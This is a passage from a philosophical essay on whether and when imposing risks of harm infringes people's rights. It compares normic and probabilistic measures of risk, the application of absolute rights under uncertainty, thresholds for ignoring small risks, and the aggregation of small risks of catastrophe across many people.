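The research project at Stockholm University criticises McCarthy's measure on different grounds, for ignoring how people feel about risk. A cautious person might prefer a certain harm of one unit to a one-in-ten chance of ten units, although McCarthy counts them as equal burdens. The project's working hypothesis is that the strength of a right depends on how much its holder values what the right protects, and that her attitude to risk is evidence of how much she values it. This implies that people who take more risks with their own safety have weaker rights against harm, which is hard to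 believe about roulette. A mountaineer may have accepted the dangers of climbing, but she hasn't accepted any from her neighbour's revolver, and playing the game on her seems no less wrong than playing it on someone who stays at home.

### Is the difference in what the agent intends?

The Risk Thesis also needs to distinguish roulette from everyday risks of the same size. Suppose the man who drives past Jones on Sundays would get just as much pleasure from playing roulette on her with one bullet in a million chambers. The game would burden her no more than the drive does and would do as much good, yet only the drive is permissible.

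Nozick suggested that driving and mining, unlike roulette, have social value and are a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith doubts that this matters. If toasters were rare, using one would not become as bad as playing roulette on people, and roulette would not become much better if a town played it every year as a cherished tradition.

McCarthy follows a suggestion of Thomson's and appeals to intention. The player intends to put Jones in danger, since that is the point of the game, whereas the driver only foresees putting him in danger. If intended bad outcomes are harder to justify, the player needs a much better reason than the driver. McCarthy treats this as another argument against a threshold. He thinks the bad outcomes that matter here are probably infringements of rights, so a one-in-a-million risk would not count as one if it infringed no right.

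Smith gives a counterexample. A man wants toast, but his toaster is broken. Somebody offers to make him a slice if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour, and he agrees. He only wants the toast and might even regret endangering her, but what he does is hardly better than playing for the thrill. Smith also reverses the case. A spiteful man who doesn't want toast turns on his toaster only because it slightly increases the chance that his neighbour will die. His motive is nasty, but it would be absurd to break his fingers or imprison him for it.

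One could reply that the man who plays for toast does intend the risk, as a means to his breakfast. Smith isn't sure whether this is right, but he says that if it is, the man who uses a toaster must intend the risk too. That doesn't seem to follow, because a toaster that could not possibly start a fire would make toast just as well, whereas a man whose host gives him toast for endangering someone must endanger her to get it. But we can remove this difference from the example. Suppose the host only wants to photograph a man pulling the trigger and doesn't care whether the gun is loaded. The man picks one of the revolvers and pulls the trigger without bothering to check the cylinder. The risk now contributes nothing to his breakfast, and the neighbour's complaint seems just as strong as before. Intention may affect how bad an act is, but it doesn't explain the moral difference between playing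 roulette for toast and using a toaster.

### How much explanation would the harm need?

Smith thinks it is a mistake to measure risk only by probability. If the player shot his neighbour, nobody would need a special explanation of how it happened. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and it was as normal for it to be in the one that fired as in any other. Similarly, any set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but nobody demands to know why those numbers came up. If a man's toaster killed his neighbour, however, we would ask whether the wiring was faulty, whether something inflammable was beside the toaster, and why he didn't put out the fire or raise the alarm.

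Smith therefore proposes a *normic* measure of risk, which depends on how abnormal the harm would be. He ranks the possible courses of events that an act might belong to, giving the most normal ones rank zero, the next most normal rank one, and so on. The abnormality of a harm is then

rank of the most normal course of events in which the act causes the harm − rank of the most normal course of events in which the agent performs the act.

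In the most normal courses of events where someone plays roulette, the bullet may be in any chamber, including the one that fires. The neighbour's death therefore has an abnormality of zero, and the normic risk to her is as high as it can be, however many revolvers there are. Suppose instead that people make toast in courses of events at rank zero, but a fatal toaster fire occurs in none below rank seven. Her death by toaster then has an abnormality of seven. According to Smith's Normic High Risk Thesis, people have a right against any act for which the abnormality of its harming them is below some threshold. With a suitable threshold, playing roulette infringes the neighbour's right but making toast does not.

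Smith accepts that adding revolvers makes the game less dangerous in another sense. He points out that most of us would like to say that doubling the number of revolvers halves the risk, that roulette is always riskier than toast, and that toast carries some risk. These claims can't all be true on a single measure, since we could keep halving the risk from roulette until it was smaller than the risk from toast. Smith therefore proposes that we have two concepts of risk. Each added revolver lowers the probability of harm, which is why low-risk roulette may be less bad than the ordinary kind, but the normic risk stays the same.

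The proposal also handles the chemical case. If somebody in a group is harmed in a normal course of events, some particular person is harmed, and that person faces a high normic risk. Nobody can therefore reduce normic risk by spreading it over more people. Smith supposes that each person downstream might swallow a little of the chemical or a lot, depending on the river's flow and how they use the water, and that only the largest amounts are harmful. If any of them swallowed a harmful amount, no special explanation would be needed. Dumping the chemical is then like playing low-risk roulette on a million people, and it infringes a million rights.

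Smith offers only a tentative answer to why rights should depend on whether a harm would need explaining. If the toaster kills someone, the man is not fully responsible for her death, because the faulty wiring or gas leak that helped cause it was outside his awareness and control. The roulette player would be fully responsible for a death, no matter how improbable it was. This seems right about both men, and it connects the measure to responsibility, which we already care about.

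### Where the normic account goes wrong

Smith's treatment of the river causes problems for him elsewhere, because most pollution works in the same way. Suppose a man lights a wood fire, and the amount of smoke his neighbour breathes depends on the wind and on when she opens her window. There is a one-in-a-billion chance that she breathes enough to bring on a fatal asthma attack. On Smith's view, if her death would need no special explanation, the man infringes her right as clearly as the roulette player does. Smith could say that a death from so little smoke *would* need explaining, but then he would have to say why a death downstream, which had a one-in-a-million chance, would not. The most obvious difference is that the death from smoke is less probable, and probability was not supposed to matter.

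The normic measure is also too coarse to measure how serious an infringement is. A revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five both put the sleeper at maximum risk, and a second player who joins in doesn't increase that risk. The philosophers Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have objected to the normic theory partly by arguing that risks add up. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that one can avoid their criticisms to some extent by reinterpreting maximal risk. For a theory of rights, the simplest solution is to use normality to determine whether an act infringes a right and probability to determine how serious the infringement is.

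Harms that are abnormal but fairly probable are more troubling. Suppose the river has a high fence around it and the law punishes trespassers, so the people downstream have no access. If somebody climbed over and drank the water, that would need explaining. Smith accepts that dumping the chemical might then infringe nobody's rights, even if the water were so toxic, or the population so large, that the chance of harming somebody was still about 63 per cent. He thinks it might even be better to dump it in the river than in the pond, partly because any victim would share responsibility for the harm.

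This may be acceptable if all the victims are reckless adults, but some could be children. And although it would be surprising if any particular person climbed the fence, it would not be surprising if one person in a million did. Smith's ranking doesn't allow for this combination, because any course of events in which somebody climbs the fence is one in which a particular person climbs it. But the combination is familiar. A government that permits toasters can be confident that a few of them will kill people, although each death will have its own explanation.

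Suppose someone points a fully loaded revolver at his neighbour and pulls the trigger with the safety catch on, and that such catches fail once in every 1,000 attempts. If she dies, we will ask why the catch failed, so her death is somewhat abnormal. It is also 600 times as probable as a death from low-risk roulette. Smith could raise his threshold to include this case, but he warns that if we raise it far enough, ordinary activities will infringe rights again. He also mentions, but doesn't develop, the option of accepting both versions of the High Risk Thesis, so that an act infringes a right if the harm is either too probable or too normal. This seems better than either version alone, and it implies that the man with the revolver infringes his neighbour's right. But it doesn't help with the fenced river, where the risk to each person is below both thresholds.

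The account is hardest to apply to a harm that has never happened before, such as the disaster that some physicists fear from the laboratory's experiment. If they are right about the laws of nature, the disaster is what happens when someone runs the experiment, and it would need no more explanation than an apple falling from a tree. If they are wrong, it can't happen. The directors could judge what is normal from past experience, but then every unprecedented disaster would be abnormal, and nobody would have a right against any of them. They could instead treat a disaster as normal whenever somebody has a theory that predicts it, but then anyone could stop any experiment by proposing such a theory, however implausible. The sensible course is to ask how credible the theory is, which is a question about probability.

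### The rights of the people who act

Steigleder thinks a theory of risk has to respect the rights of agents as well as the rights of the people they endanger, and he starts by proposing a principle for each rather than a threshold of either kind. One is that everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason. The other is that everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. He argues that forbidding every risk would restrict agents so severely that their rights would no longer count equally with those of the people exposed. He still gives priority to protecting people from risk, because only the agent can decide whether to act.

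The first of these principles gives people a right only against risks imposed *without sufficient reason*, so someone with a sufficient reason does not infringe it. This avoids trivializing rights, but it brings back the objection to specificationism that we must know which acts are permissible before we can say what the right is. Steigleder admits that the principles give only a general direction, and he tries to make them more definite by dividing risks into two kinds. F-risks, or risks to freedom, are those that we could not forbid in general without restricting agents too much. All others are W-risks, or risks to well-being, and people may impose them only for special reasons.

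Some F-risks are risks of minor or reparable harm. A woman may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if she is careful and could afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition with a dedication to the owner's grandfather. Steigleder also counts some risks of death as F-risks, if the agent can control them well enough to be sufficiently certain that nobody will die. His examples include gas stoves and careful driving. If the driver stops paying attention, the same danger becomes a W-risk.

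This distinction gives plausible answers in the counterexamples to the threshold. Making toast resembles using a gas stove, so it is presumably an F-risk. The roulette player has no control over where the bullet stops, so he imposes a W-risk however many revolvers he has, even if he plays only to get toast. Dumping the chemical in either place creates a W-risk, since the man can't control it once it is in the water, and he ought to pay for safe disposal. If he had to dump it in one of the two places, he should use the pond, because Steigleder thinks we should prefer the lesser risk. Steigleder would probably judge the spiteful man with the toaster more harshly than Smith would, since he says a risk is not an F-risk if it is part of the purpose of the act.

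However, the idea of control is not entirely clear. Even a careful driver may have a heart attack or hit a child who runs into the road, and Steigleder describes driving as a controversial example. He requires only that the agent be sufficiently certain that he will do no harm. But somebody who plays roulette with 200 million revolvers has much better grounds for this certainty than any driver. Steigleder could answer that the certainty must come from the agent's care and not from luck. This seems right, though the player might object that using so many revolvers was a way of taking care.

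Steigleder gives three reasons that can justify a W-risk. The people exposed may have consented to it. It may protect a more important right, as when someone risks damaging property to save a life. Or it may belong to a practice that everyone needs. Criminal courts will sometimes convict innocent people, for example, but each of us may still be safer with courts than without them. Steigleder requires that such a practice protect the rights of everyone it endangers better than they would be protected without it, and that society help those who come to harm. The owner of the tank therefore can't justify the risk by the benefit to his customers, unless his neighbours are also better protected because factories like his exist.

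Steigleder also classes a risk as a W-risk if it could harm a great many people, even if it appears controllable. The laboratory's directors therefore can't rely on their safety record, and would need one of his three reasons. This answer is more helpful than a numerical threshold because it doesn't depend on a probability that nobody knows. But Steigleder counts only real or realistic possibilities of harm as risks. He calls a possibility realistic if it is reasonable to assume it before the outcome is known, but he doesn't say what makes an assumption reasonable. If the directors think the physicists' worries are unfounded, they will deny that they are imposing any risk.

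He is most tentative about emergencies. He holds that we may not sacrifice one person to save others, however many there are, so at least some rights are absolute. But he also thinks that a very good chance of saving many people might justify exposing someone else to a smaller chance of severe harm, since probably nobody will get hurt. If that person dies, the rescuers will have killed one person to save the others, but they may not have violated an absolute right, because when they acted they knew only that this might happen.

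## Can an absolute right be applied when outcomes are uncertain?

In Steigleder's example, rescuers may risk one person's life for a very good chance of saving many, but they may not sacrifice her. Anyone who believes in absolute rights has to explain how both can be true. If killing an innocent person is wrong whatever good would come of it, they have to say whether an act with some probability *p* of killing one is also wrong.

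Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006 with a case that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. You believe you ought to kill people who are trying to murder others, and that you must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. But you can't tell whether either skier knows about the avalanche. The problem is how sure you must be that a skier is a murderer before you may shoot him.

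In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) prefers to discuss criminal punishment because some absolutists would let you shoot even an innocent skier. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Views like hers give one consideration *lexical priority* over another, meaning that no amount of the lesser consideration can outweigh the greater one.

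### Where the ban begins

One of three answers Huemer considers is the zero tolerance view, on which the ban applies whenever *p* is greater than zero. No court could then convict anyone, since there is always some chance that the defendant is innocent. On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer adds that nobody could go near anyone else, because any of us might be carrying a deadly disease. Someone with an absolute duty to keep promises couldn't avoid the risk of breaking one even by staying at home, since he might have promised to be somewhere else and forgotten.

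Zero tolerance also gives the wrong answer when every option is risky. In Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), a doctor has to choose between three medicines for a patient who will die without treatment. One has a 20 per cent chance of killing her, another has a 1 per cent chance, and the third has a tiny chance. Clearly the doctor should choose the third. But if a death is infinitely bad, so is any chance of one, because a fraction of infinity is still infinity. The three medicines would then be equally bad.

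The opposite view is that the ban applies only when an act is certain to kill. But hardly any act is certain to kill, since guns jam and poisons fail, so the ban would almost never apply. Someone who holds this view can still require the benefits of a risky act to be much greater than the harm, but in practice they then treat the right as strong rather than absolute.

Most people would probably choose a threshold *t* between these extremes. Above *t*, no benefit could justify the act, while below it a large enough benefit could. This threshold determines only whether anything could justify imposing a risk, whereas the one in the High Risk Thesis determines whether the risk infringes a right.

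Suppose that *t* is 5 per cent, and that two defendants each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Punishing either would do a great deal of good, so the court may punish each of them. But if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one defendant is innocent is

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784, or 7.84 per cent.

This is above the threshold, so the court may punish either defendant but not both. Huemer thinks this violates a very plausible principle, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. Under this principle, if you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and may do the other whether or not you do the first, then you may do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases such as a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both.

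Demanding stronger evidence only delays the problem. If each convicted defendant has a 1 per cent chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent passes 5 per cent with the sixth conviction and is more than 99.99 per cent after a thousand.

A reader of Fake Nous defended Anscombe by distinguishing between knowingly punishing an innocent person and knowing that one has punished some innocent person or other. Similarly, the reader argues, a sane person can know that some of her beliefs are false, but she can't knowingly believe something false. This is a good reply to the charge that Anscombe, by her own words, condemns every court, but it doesn't settle how sure a judge must be of a particular defendant's guilt.

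### Counting trials and counting victims

One could instead count the risks that people have already imposed. After convicting the first defendant, the court would have used up most of its 5 per cent and could convict the second only on much stronger evidence. Huemer attributes roughly this view to the philosopher Patrick Hawley. The view leads to strange results in practice. If every court's convictions count towards the same total, the standard of proof must rise towards certainty as more trials take place. If only a juror's own convictions count, the evidence needed to convict a man depends on who is on his jury and how often they have served before.

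Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch apply the threshold to each person separately. Each defendant faced a 4 per cent chance of wrongful punishment, and nobody can complain about the combined chance of 7.84 per cent, because nobody faced it. Two risks to the *same* person could still together exceed the threshold, but Huemer grants that this may be less troubling because such cases are rarer.

He has a more serious objection. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and a soldier in a just war can end it in two ways, both of which would save many times more lives than they would take. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Each resident of the ten cities has only a 10 per cent chance of dying, so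 the threshold allows the soldier to destroy the city but not to shoot the brother, which is absurd.

Tenenbaum makes a similar objection in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017). Suppose that if a man drives to the shops for running shoes, his car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person, who could be anyone in the world. Each person's chance of dying is about one in seven billion, but surely the man may not drive. Aboodi and his colleagues could reply that even below the threshold, a benefit must be large enough to justify the harm, and a pair of shoes doesn't justify a death. But this reply doesn't work for the city, because destroying it saves far more lives than it takes.

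### Can the threshold be derived?

A threshold also seems arbitrary, with no clear reason to choose 5 per cent over 4 or 6. Tarsney tries to derive one from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level or better, and for some level it is more likely to.

For example, suppose you can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give you an even chance of winning at least $1, but only the second gives you a chance of winning $2. It would be irrational to prefer the first ticket, even though it pays more if the coin lands heads.

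Suppose a woman has tickets to a game this afternoon, but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house. She can't reach the friend to check. Leaving the promise aside, the game is worth 20 to her and painting is worth 5. If promises are absolute, keeping one is better than any ordinary good and breaking one is worse than any ordinary harm. These are her chances of an outcome at least as good as each of these levels.

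| | Worth at least 5 | Worth at least 20 | As good as keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting, if the chance that she promised is 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Game, if the chance that she promised is 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Painting, if the chance that she promised is 49% | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| Game, if the chance that she promised is 49% | 51% | 51% | 0% |

At 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so she ought to paint. At 49 per cent, the game gives her a slightly better chance of an outcome worth at least 20, so neither option dominates. The threshold in this simple case is therefore one half. The threshold can be lower if she also thinks her team might lose, and Tarsney gives an example where it is 40 per cent.

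Even so, a threshold of this size seems far too high for killing or punishing the innocent. Tarsney agrees that a judge should worry about a 49 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent. He replies that dominance is only a minimum requirement, and that a believer in absolute duties could argue for stricter requirements on other grounds. But then we need those other grounds to justify a threshold of 5 per cent for punishment.

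The derivation also assumes that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good. This assumption seems strange when applied to not killing someone. A man who decides not to play roulette on his neighbour has done what he owes her, but he has hardly achieved anything of supreme value. If his restraint has only ordinary value, dominance doesn't forbid the game at any probability of death below one, since playing still gives him some chance of the outcome he would enjoy most. Tarsney says in a note that the assumption is unnecessary when an agent is uncertain enough about the background value of all his options, and that the threshold can then be as low as we like. But then the risk the player may impose on his neighbour depends partly on his uncertainty about things that have nothing to do with her.

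### From one risky act to certain killing

Tarsney solves the problem of the two skiers by judging each choice separately. If you may shoot either of them, you may shoot both, even though the chance that at least one is innocent is then above the threshold. This holds even if you choose to kill both with a single bullet, because in his view you are making two choices with one movement. But if you can't shoot them separately, and must either kill both with one bullet or let both go, you are making only one choice, and you may not fire. Whether you may kill both with one bullet therefore depends on whether you could have shot them one at a time. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but thinks any absolutist has to accept something at least as bad.

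He argues for this with a series of cases. Suppose someone may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people in different places may each run such a risk, with a different victim and a different ten to save. If they may, so may one woman who does it a thousand times in her life. She may also do it all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or a master button that has the same effect. Then suppose, one step at a time, that only the master button exists, that the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and that she knows their names.

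She is now certain to kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutists say nobody may do, but it is hard to see which step made the difference. Tarsney's view that the absolutist should object when the separate buttons disappear is hard to accept, because the woman presses the same master button as before, with the same beliefs about what will happen. Objecting when the risks become linked is no easier to defend, because before that step she was already almost certain to kill at least one innocent person and could expect to kill ten.

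### Ignoring small risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that absolutists can do better with tools decision theorists already have. As Smith explains the proposal, one tool gives each outcome two scores and compares outcomes by the first, using the second only to break ties. If a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But a death is no longer infinitely bad, so the doctor can compare the three medicines by their average first scores and choose the safest.

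These scores don't yet represent an absolute right. If the first score counts deaths, killing one person to save two improves it. To represent an absolute right against being killed, the score would have to count only killings by the person deciding. Smith thinks decision theory is flexible enough to match the verdicts of views that include absolute rights, but leaves open whether it can capture the reasons behind them.

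Two scores also don't solve the problem of small risks. Under this approach, you still may not drive to the pharmacy for a friend with a headache, because the drive carries some chance of a fatal accident and the first score always takes priority. Lee-Stronach therefore lets us leave an outcome out of the calculation if its probability is small enough. We can then ignore the possible accident, and the headache is reason enough to drive.

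Smith objects that this makes the answer depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose we ignore chances below one in five million, and you could give your friend a random pill from a pile of 10 million. Ten are poisoned, and the rest would cure her headache. If "she takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its chance is one in a million, and you may not give her a pill. But if each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, so you may ignore all ten and give her a pill. If each harmless pill is also a separate outcome, every outcome is below the threshold and there is nothing left to evaluate.

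Lee-Stronach saw this danger and suggested ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable *compared with* the most probable one. This always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but which outcomes we may ignore still depends on how we describe them. If we count each of the 10 million pills as a separate outcome, all are equally probable, so we may ignore none of them. But if we group the harmless pills into a single outcome and still count each poisoned pill separately, every poisoned pill is improbable by comparison, so we may ignore them all.

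Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal on his normic measure. You may ignore the chance of a fatal accident on a short, careful drive, but never the chance of picking a poisoned pill at random, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. He proves that under this rule, dividing outcomes more and more finely eventually stops making a difference.

This is an advantage over any rule that uses probability alone. But under Smith's rule, no number of relieved headaches would justify handing out pills from a pile with one poisoned pill in a billion. The rule can also let people ignore harms that are abnormal but quite likely, as with the fenced river. Smith finds this troubling and leaves it for later work, though he notes that the rule permits people to ignore such harms but doesn't require them to, and that they could use a stricter threshold when the stakes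 are high.

### Endangering as a different kind of act

All these proposals start with a ban on killing and then specify how it applies to a probability of killing. Tenenbaum rejects this approach. He argues that we cannot multiply the force of a duty by a probability, because duties concern how we act rather than which results we bring about. Killing someone, endangering her and exposing her to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and each can have its own rule. For example, the rules might forbid killing, allow endangering others only for a very significant good, and allow trivial risks for the sake of small goods.

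These kinds of act need not correspond to ranges of probability. Tenenbaum says he is such a terrible shot that his passenger might be more likely to die in his car than if Tenenbaum fired a few shots at him from ten metres away. Even so, shooting at the passenger endangers him in a way that giving him a lift doesn't. Low-risk roulette and driving differ in the same way, and Tenenbaum's description of the difference seems right.

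On his view, you may shoot a skier if you know that he is trying to kill people, and otherwise you may not. The chances that each skier is innocent don't directly affect whether you may shoot, so they can't add up to more than a threshold.

But requiring knowledge leads to a similar problem. A soldier may know each time he shoots that his target is an aggressor, and also know that he will probably make a mistake over a long war. Tenenbaum replies that a series of acts can itself be an act of another kind. Suppose a man sometimes takes his dog to work, although a colleague is allergic and would have a severe reaction if the three of them were trapped in the lift. He may do this because the chance is so small. But if he takes a job operating the lift and brings the dog every day, he seriously endangers her. Similarly, cycling to one concert can be sensible even if cycling the same route to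 work for ten years would be foolish.

Tenenbaum therefore accepts that each act in a series can be permissible even when the whole series is not, and he thinks this counts in favour of his view. This is plausible in the lift case. He can't say on which day the man must start leaving the dog at home, but perhaps nobody else can either.

Another of Tenenbaum's examples is harder for his view to handle. A man charges children to stroke a llama, which he knows doesn't spit. Then he learns that one girl has an allergy so severe that she would be in agony for the rest of her life if it spat. He should now turn her away, although the llama is no more likely to spit than before. Tenenbaum suggests that with so much at stake, the man may no longer *know* that it won't spit. If so, knowing that a harm won't happen takes better evidence when the harm is worse. That is hard to distinguish from weighing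 the probability of a harm against its size, which Tenenbaum wanted to avoid.

### If rights are strong but not absolute

The simplest way to avoid these difficulties is to accept that enough good can justify infringing any right, and that a smaller risk of infringement needs less good to justify it, as Sobel does. In Huemer's general formula, if the reason against an act that is certain to infringe a right has a finite weight *W*, the reason against an act with probability *p* of infringing it has weight *p* × *W*.

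Suppose you may kill an innocent person only to save more than 100 others. Then an act with a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person must do more good than saving four lives. Two such acts must together do more good than saving eight, whether one person does them or two, and whether they happen together or years apart. There is no threshold for the combined risk to cross. The relevant figure for the two acts is the expected number of killings, 0.08, rather than the 7.84 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person. The expected number is higher because it counts twice the small chance that both acts kill someone.

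Tarsney describes Seth Lazar's decision theory for duties similarly, as one that gives moral requirements finite values and uses a broadly expected-value method. According to Tenenbaum, Lazar treats passing this calculation as sufficient for an act to be permissible, so an act that fails may be permissible too. Tarsney thinks this approach gives up most of what distinguished duties from a concern for good results. That seems too harsh, since someone who may not kill one person to save 50 does not simply try to produce the best outcome.

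Lazar and Lee-Stronach have also explored a way of ranking deaths above headaches without using infinite values. Smith illustrates this by counting the first headache as 1, the next as a half, the next as a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches 2. If a death counted as 2 million, preventing enough headaches could justify a chance of death below one in a million but never a greater one. This would explain where a threshold comes from. However, Smith objects that this method values people's wellbeing unequally, since the thousandth person's headache counts for almost nothing although it hurts as much as the first person's.

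Anyone who thinks rights are strong but not absolute has to accept that an act that is certain to kill an innocent person is sometimes permissible. Absolutists find this intolerable. But few people are confident that killing one person would be wrong if it were the only way to save everyone else, and even Nozick left room for an exception in a catastrophe. Huemer asks what evidence could favour absolutism over the view that only extreme circumstances justify such an act. Absolutists can appeal to their conviction that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, but they still have to say whether it is permissible to take a 4 per cent chance of doing one of them.

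### Small chances of enormous harms

A rule that ignores small probabilities is most dangerous when the possible harm is largest. Suppose again that we ignore chances below one in five million. We would then ignore a one-in-10-million chance of killing one person, which is an expected loss of a ten-millionth of a life. If the laboratory's experiment had the same chance of killing all eight billion people, we would ignore an expected loss of 800 lives. If 1,000 laboratories each ran such an experiment every year, the rule would let every director ignore the danger, although the chance of a disaster within a century would be about 1 per cent.

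With ordinary risks, people can correct a threshold that is too high. If they have set it too high for toasters, they will learn this from the number of fires and can lower it. Nobody will be able to correct the threshold after a disaster that kills everyone.

Lee-Stronach accepts that the threshold may depend on the stakes, so he could lower it for larger harms. But to keep the expected number of deaths the same as in the one-person case, the threshold for killing eight billion people would have to be one in 40 quadrillion. No director could show that a new experiment was that safe, so this rule would forbid nearly as much as zero tolerance. Lowering the threshold in proportion to the harm also amounts to weighing probability against harm, which absolutists were trying to avoid.

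Giving the right a finite weight leads to a more moderate answer. If justifying a killing requires as much good as saving 100 lives, then justifying a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone requires as much good as saving 80,000 lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance requires less than saving one. So the directors needn't cancel every experiment that someone theorizes could be catastrophic. But they and the worried physicists may disagree about which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, and the higher one requires the experiment to do 100,000 times as much good as the lower one.

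## Does it matter that a catastrophe would reach everyone, including people not yet born?

If the laboratory's experiment has a one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people, its expected death toll is 800, the same as that of a factory certain to kill 800 people. A theory that gives each right a finite weight and multiplies it by the probability of infringement therefore treats the two alike. But the factory will leave survivors who can mourn the dead, sue the owners and have children, while the experiment would leave no one if it went wrong. This difference may have nothing to do with rights, since each victim loses her own life in either case.

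### Eight thousand deaths or a small chance of eight billion

Imagine that a company could release either of two gases into the atmosphere, each of which would give everyone alive a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The first, an allergy gas, kills people who react badly to it, and one person's reaction makes nobody else's more likely. The second, a chain-reaction gas, is harmless unless it sets off a process in the upper atmosphere that kills everyone. The risks from the allergy gas are statistically independent, while those from the chain-reaction gas are perfectly correlated.

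The number of deaths from the allergy gas has a standard deviation of

√(8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.999999) ≈ 89,

so the gas would almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people.

| | Allergy gas | Chain-reaction gas |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected number of deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely result | about 8,000 deaths | no deaths |
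| Chance that somebody dies | practically certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Each person is in the same danger from either gas, so someone who considers only her own risk has the same complaint about both, and the High Risk Thesis and the Risk Thesis give no reason to distinguish them. Adding up everyone's burdens helped McCarthy explain why nobody should dump the chemical in the river, but it doesn't distinguish the gases either, because the totals are equal. A limit on the chance of killing *anybody* does distinguish them, but it forbids the allergy gas and may permit the other one. That will seem right to people who object most to a company's knowing that it will kill, but backwards to people who care most about the survival of humanity.

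A person's own complaint might depend on what happens to everyone else, because the correlation between deaths affects her interests, though in both directions. A woman with ten close friends and relatives has about a 10-in-a-million chance of losing at least one of them to the allergy gas. The chain-reaction gas could not kill any of them and leave her alive, which counts in its favour. But her children would almost certainly grow up if the allergy gas killed her, whereas the chain-reaction gas would kill them too. A hermit who cares about nobody would have no such reason to prefer either gas, and it is hard to believe that the case against ending humanity depends on whether people care about others.

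### Do people's claims add up?

Contractualists hold that an act is permissible only if one can justify it to each person it affects, and some of them think this means comparing people's chances beforehand. Frick (2015) defends this approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying from the virus. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 children will die. Frick thinks one may still choose the riskier vaccine, since it gives every child the better prospect.

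Suppose instead that the riskier vaccine will either work for every child or, with a probability of 0.1 per cent, fail for all of them. Each child's prospects are the same as before, so on Frick's approach the vaccine is just as justifiable to her. That seems acceptable in this example. A health minister might even prefer a 99.9 per cent chance that no child dies to the near certainty of 1,000 deaths. So correlation alone does not seem to make a risk worse. If the chain-reaction gas is worse than the allergy gas, that is probably because it could leave nobody alive.

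The children's interests all favour the same vaccine, while the gases benefit the company and endanger everyone else. In *Risks and weak aggregation*, Walen (2020) thinks it is a mistake to model risk the same way in both kinds of case, and recommends going by people's chances beforehand only when their claims do not conflict.

When claims do conflict, comparing chances one person at a time gives bad results. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* (2018), imagines a choice between giving one man, Xavier, an even chance of dying and giving each of many other people a one-in-10-million chance. Any one of these people would have a duty to accept so small a risk to spare Xavier such a large one. If we compare each of them with Xavier separately, we should therefore protect him however many of them there are. With eight billion of them, we would accept 800 expected deaths to avoid half an expected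 death. Lazar thinks this is obviously wrong, and it would be just as wrong to ignore the laboratory's experiment because each person's share of the danger is so small.

Lazar still wants to limit when losses to different people can be added up, because he thinks one should save a life rather than spare any number of people a brief headache. He suggests that a smaller loss doesn't count against a larger one if a person would have a duty to bear the smaller loss to prevent the larger. People must put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches don't count against lives. But they don't have to give up their legs to save a stranger, so lost legs do count, and enough of them can outweigh a life.

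For risks, he proposes weighing the danger to one person against the total expected harm to others. He imagines two terrorist attacks, one in an airport lounge and one in a busier subway station. Each would kill 100 people on average, but the subway attack would endanger more people, each with a lower chance of dying. How much danger someone is obligated to face to prevent an attack seems to depend much more on the 100 expected deaths than on how many people share the risk.

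This lets a rights theorist take a worldwide risk seriously, but it doesn't distinguish the two gases. If the theorist discounts harms in proportion to their probability, as Lazar mostly does for simplicity, the total claims against each gas are the same. A theorist who doesn't discount this way would have to explain why a life counts for more, or less, when others are lost with it.

The philosopher Tomi Francis also defends adding up small risks of serious harm. In his example, 100 Texans will certainly die unless someone helps them, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, so the expected number of deaths in New York is 800. Francis argues we should sometimes prevent a small risk to many people rather than certain harm to a few. He thinks comparing people's chances beforehand gives too much priority to victims we can identify. He also objects that judging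 by outcomes fails to respect the separateness of persons, the idea that a benefit to one person does not make up for a loss to another.

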